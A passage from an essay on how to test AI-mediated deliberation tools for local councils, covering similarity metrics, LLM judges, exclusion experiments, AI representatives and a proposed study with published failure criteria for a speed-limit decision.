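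Text similarity is a particularly weak measure of agreement. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) used the cosine similarity between participants' initial positions and the proposals they accepted, and acknowledges that this may miss qualitative aspects of agreement. The measure also gives a lower score to proposals that participants accepted after changing their minds. *DOCKET* (2026) compared claims generated by language models with claims in real public comments on proposed US regulations. Between 83% and 92% of the generated claims passed a threshold for similarity to a real claim, but only 15–20% made the same point as a real claim, according to an LLM judge. Another 55–63% were on topic but made a point that no commenter had made. Of the real claims for which the judge found a generated claim that agreed or disagreed, 18% had both from a single run.

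Predicted payoffs are reliable only if the preference model is right. The test of AI representatives by Jarrett and colleagues relied on such predictions, and the simulated people in the study by Anthis and colleagues may have been easier to satisfy than real ones. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) describes a check in which models answer as men and as women about claims such as "A circle is round", on which nobody would expect the sexes to differ. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and a model called Titan all produced statistically significant differences. These models are old and newer ones might pass, but the check is easy to run. A council could use it to test whether a preference model predicts disagreement between couriers and parents on such claims, and if it does, the council shouldn't rely on the model's predictions about speed limits.

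### When 90% agree on a sentence

Suppose 1,000 residents vote on the statement "The council should make the roads near our schools safer", and 900 endorse it. Half of the supporters take this to mean a 30 km/h zone, and the other half new pedestrian crossings. The council can afford only one. If it creates the zone and cites 90% support, only 450 people will get what they thought they had endorsed.

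People may also accept the policy they didn't have in mind, so the even split doesn't prove there is no consensus. The council can find out by asking everyone about both policies.

| Residents | Would accept the zone | Would accept the crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 450 who had the zone in mind | 450 | 300 |
| 450 who had the crossings in mind | 100 | 450 |
| 100 who rejected the statement | 0 | 0 |
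| Total | 550 (55%) | 750 (75%) |

Based on these answers, the crossings have broad support, which the council couldn't have learned from the 90%. If only 30 people on each side would accept the other policy, each policy would have 48% support, and the statement would have hidden a deadlock.

Anyone who tries to maximise support has a reason to write vague statements. In the Agora study, some students saw only how predicted support changed when they edited a policy, while others could also hear the interviewees' reasons. One student without access to the reasons told Ravi and colleagues about "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. The students with access to the reasons scored higher on the researchers' measure of statement quality (0.46 against 0.35), but the difference was just short of statistical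 significance. Most of the difference came from acknowledging other people's views, and these students' policies were hardly more specific.

That measure combines four scores:

quality = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a valid statement and 0 for an irrelevant one. S is a score for specificity from 0 to 3, J is a score for the reasons from 0 to 2, and P is 1 if the statement acknowledges another perspective. "Our streets should be safe for everyone" gives at most a general direction (S = 1) and no reasons, so it would score about 0.11. A plan that sets a limit, a place and the hours could get full marks for specificity but score only 0.33. If it also got full marks for its reasons and acknowledged that couriers would lose time, it would score 1. A council that mainly wants to know whether it can act on a statement should look at specificity separately.

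Designers can also instruct a model to avoid vagueness. PROSE, by Boehmer and colleagues, prompts the model for a single clear stance and a very high level of detail, and requires statements of at least eight or ten words, depending on the dataset. This rules out empty slogans, but a long statement about school safety could still describe parking and crossing guards' uniforms in detail and leave out the speed limit.

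### Can a language model judge whether someone feels represented?

The evidence suggests that LLM judges work much better for questions about a text than for questions about a person.

In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a model and four people labelled the stance of 40 statements. For each statement, the researchers compared the model's label and each person's label with the average of the other three people's labels. The model was closer to that average in 36 of 160 comparisons and the person in 10, with 114 ties. Ravi and colleagues found similarly strong agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and human coders on how specific a policy was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. However, they used only 12 statements, which the coders had already used to refine their instructions.

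Judging whether Bram would feel represented is harder because it depends on what matters to him, which he may not have written down. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that general-purpose judges' ratings correlated at about 0.30 to 0.35 with people's own ratings of how well a summary represented them. Some of the shortfall may come from people rating inconsistently, which can't be measured here because nobody gave a rating twice. If two ratings by the same person correlated at 0.7, a perfect judge would reach about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7), still far above what these judges achieved.

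Results from 2026 also vary with the task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* compared an LLM judge with three human raters. The correlation was 0.575 for images that people had tried to match to a target, 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for humorous acronyms. The researchers note that people often disagree about humour. Feeling represented by a statement is probably more like finding a joke funny than judging how well an image matches a target.

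A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models check summaries several times. Llama 3.1 averaged 59.1% accuracy in single runs, on a measure where guessing would give 50%. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised this to 61.4%. Repetition reduces randomness but does not remove a bias that affects every run. Adding a second model can expose such a bias without showing which model is right. For example, the two judges that Low and colleagues used gave the same method 26% and 87%.

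A council also has to decide whose representation to check. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asked 1,000 people on each of two topics whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. The trained judge scored summaries lower on how well they represented people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for the effects of AI. The study also used embeddings to find people whose opinions were unusual for their group, and the summaries represented them less well too. But fewer than 10% of the people in either set were in both. One person, for example, made an unusual comment about using AI to ferment kombucha but didn't feel part of a minority. Software that searches for unusual comments would therefore miss most of the people who feel outnumbered, so a council has to ask participants whether they feel that way.

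### Leaving somebody out

A system could get high endorsement by writing sensible statements that suit most people, without using what the group's members wrote. Bakker and colleagues tested for this in groups of five by having their system write some of the statements from only three or four members' opinions. All five members rated the statements without knowing whether the system had used their own opinion.

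The people left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of quality were only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance. If the system had merely written appealing text, leaving someone out shouldn't have affected how much they agreed. The experiment is good evidence that the system used individual opinions, and it doesn't depend on any model's predictions.

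The effect is modest, though, because people whose opinions the system had ignored rated the statements only about half a point lower. Most of the appeal therefore came from something else. Another member had probably often made the same point, since everyone started on the same side for about half of the questions. A stricter test would leave out the opinion of a group's only dissenter and measure the gap for such dissenters alone. The effect also doesn't show that the system understood anyone. A program that copied a phrase from each opinion might produce a similar gap, because people like to see their own words.

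An organiser can also remove one person's contribution and run the system again. Language models write something different each time, so a single rerun proves little. The organiser could generate 20 statements with Bram's opinion and 20 without it, shuffle them, and have him rate them without knowing which are which. If his average rating is 4.6 with his opinion included and 4.1 without it, his contribution moved the result half a point in his favour. If there is no difference, the system may not have used his opinion, or another courier may have made the same point. Removing both couriers' contributions would help distinguish these explanations.

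In a town of 10,000, removing one person should barely change the consensus, so the organiser would need to remove whole groups, such as everyone who drives for a living. Removing people who write well should also change the consensus about as much as removing people who write badly.

Bram could compare the statements produced with and without his opinion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes from a review of critiques that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions. The comparison would give Bram something specific to contest.

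### Asking again, and asking someone else

A survey several weeks later can show whether support lasts, but it needs a comparison group. Suppose 75% of participants accept the crossings at the end of a discussion and 60% still do six weeks later. If support among residents who only read about the plan also fell by 15 points, outside events probably explain the drop. If their support held steady, some participants may have agreed for reasons specific to the discussion, such as wanting to finish or get along.

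For AI representatives, the obvious test is to have users rank the statements themselves before they see their agent's ranking. With five statements there are ten pairs to put in order. Suppose Bram's agent orders eight of them as he does. That sounds good until we learn that another resident, picked at random, typically agrees with him on seven, and that Bram agrees with his own earlier ranking on nine. A fairer score takes both into account:

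fidelity = (agent's matches − stranger's matches) / (user's own repeat matches − stranger's matches)

For Bram this gives (8 − 7) / (9 − 7) = 0.5, so the agent captured about half of the preferences that are both stable and specific to him. An agent that did no better than a stranger would score 0.

A fresh random sample of residents can then vote on the resulting statement. They have put no effort into it and have no mediator to please, so their support is harder to dismiss. Fish and colleagues used a fresh sample, but only to rate how well the statements captured people's views. Low support is harder to interpret, because the fresh sample hasn't heard the arguments. The council could give half of the sample the same briefing as the participants. If the briefed half supports the plan and the other half doesn't, the plan probably needs explaining. If both halves reject it, the town doesn't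 share the participants' consensus.

### A study that the system could fail

A council could combine these tests in one study. It would invite 2,000 randomly chosen residents and assign them at random to five groups of 400. An independent team would first write five speed limit policies, each detailed enough to carry out.

| Group | What its members do | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | Write opinions, critique drafts and rank them, in groups of five | The system itself |
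| Human mediator | Follow the same steps with a professional writing the drafts | Whether the AI does as well as a person |
| Reflection | Read the briefing, write an opinion alone, and rate the other groups' statements | The effect of thinking without a mediator |
| AI representatives | Give an interview and let agents do the rest | The effect of being absent |
| Fresh sample | Vote on the results at the end, half of them after reading the briefing | Whether support extends to the town |

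Before the process, just after it and six weeks later, people in the first four groups would privately rank the five policies and mark the ones they could accept. People represented by agents would also rank the candidate statements before seeing their agent's ranking, and again a week later. Everyone who endorsed a statement would say which of the five policies it called for. The ballot would include a decoy, and a list experiment with the fresh sample could detect hidden opponents if there were many.

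The council should publish in advance which results would count against the system. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable.

| Test | Result that would count against the system |
|---|---|
| Decoy | The empty statement gets as much endorsement as the winner |
| Meaning | Fewer than two-thirds of supporters name the same policy |
| Acceptance | Fewer than half of the participants could accept that policy |
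| Exclusion | Dissenters agree no less when the system leaves them out |
| Human comparison | Acceptance is at least 10 points lower than with the human mediator |
| Six weeks later | Acceptance falls at least 10 points more than in the reflection group |
| Agents | Agents match their users no better than a stranger does |
| Fresh sample | Fewer than half of the briefed residents accept the policy |

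A language model could help check whether a statement is specific, with people rechecking a sample of its scores. The council can ask residents whether they feel represented, so it shouldn't use a model to decide that.

Members of a small group influence each other, so 400 people in groups of five provide less information than 400 separate individuals. If the correlation between the answers of two members of the same group is 0.2, the 400 people provide about as much information as 222 individuals. The margin of error on a difference between two such samples of 400 is then about nine percentage points, so the study could detect a large failure but could easily miss a five-point one.

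The human mediators would be a large expense. Alsobay and colleagues found that professionals charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so mediating 80 groups at four a day would cost $30,000 to $60,000. For comparison, Bakker and colleagues' whole study, with 3,211 participants, cost about £46,000. A cheaper study could use fewer human-mediated groups and accept a wider margin of error.

The exclusion test needs some deception, because people who know that the system left out their opinions may rate the statement lower for that reason alone. A council shouldn't secretly ignore residents in a real decision, but it could run the test on a practice question, warn everyone that the system might leave out some opinions, and afterwards tell each person whether the system used theirs.
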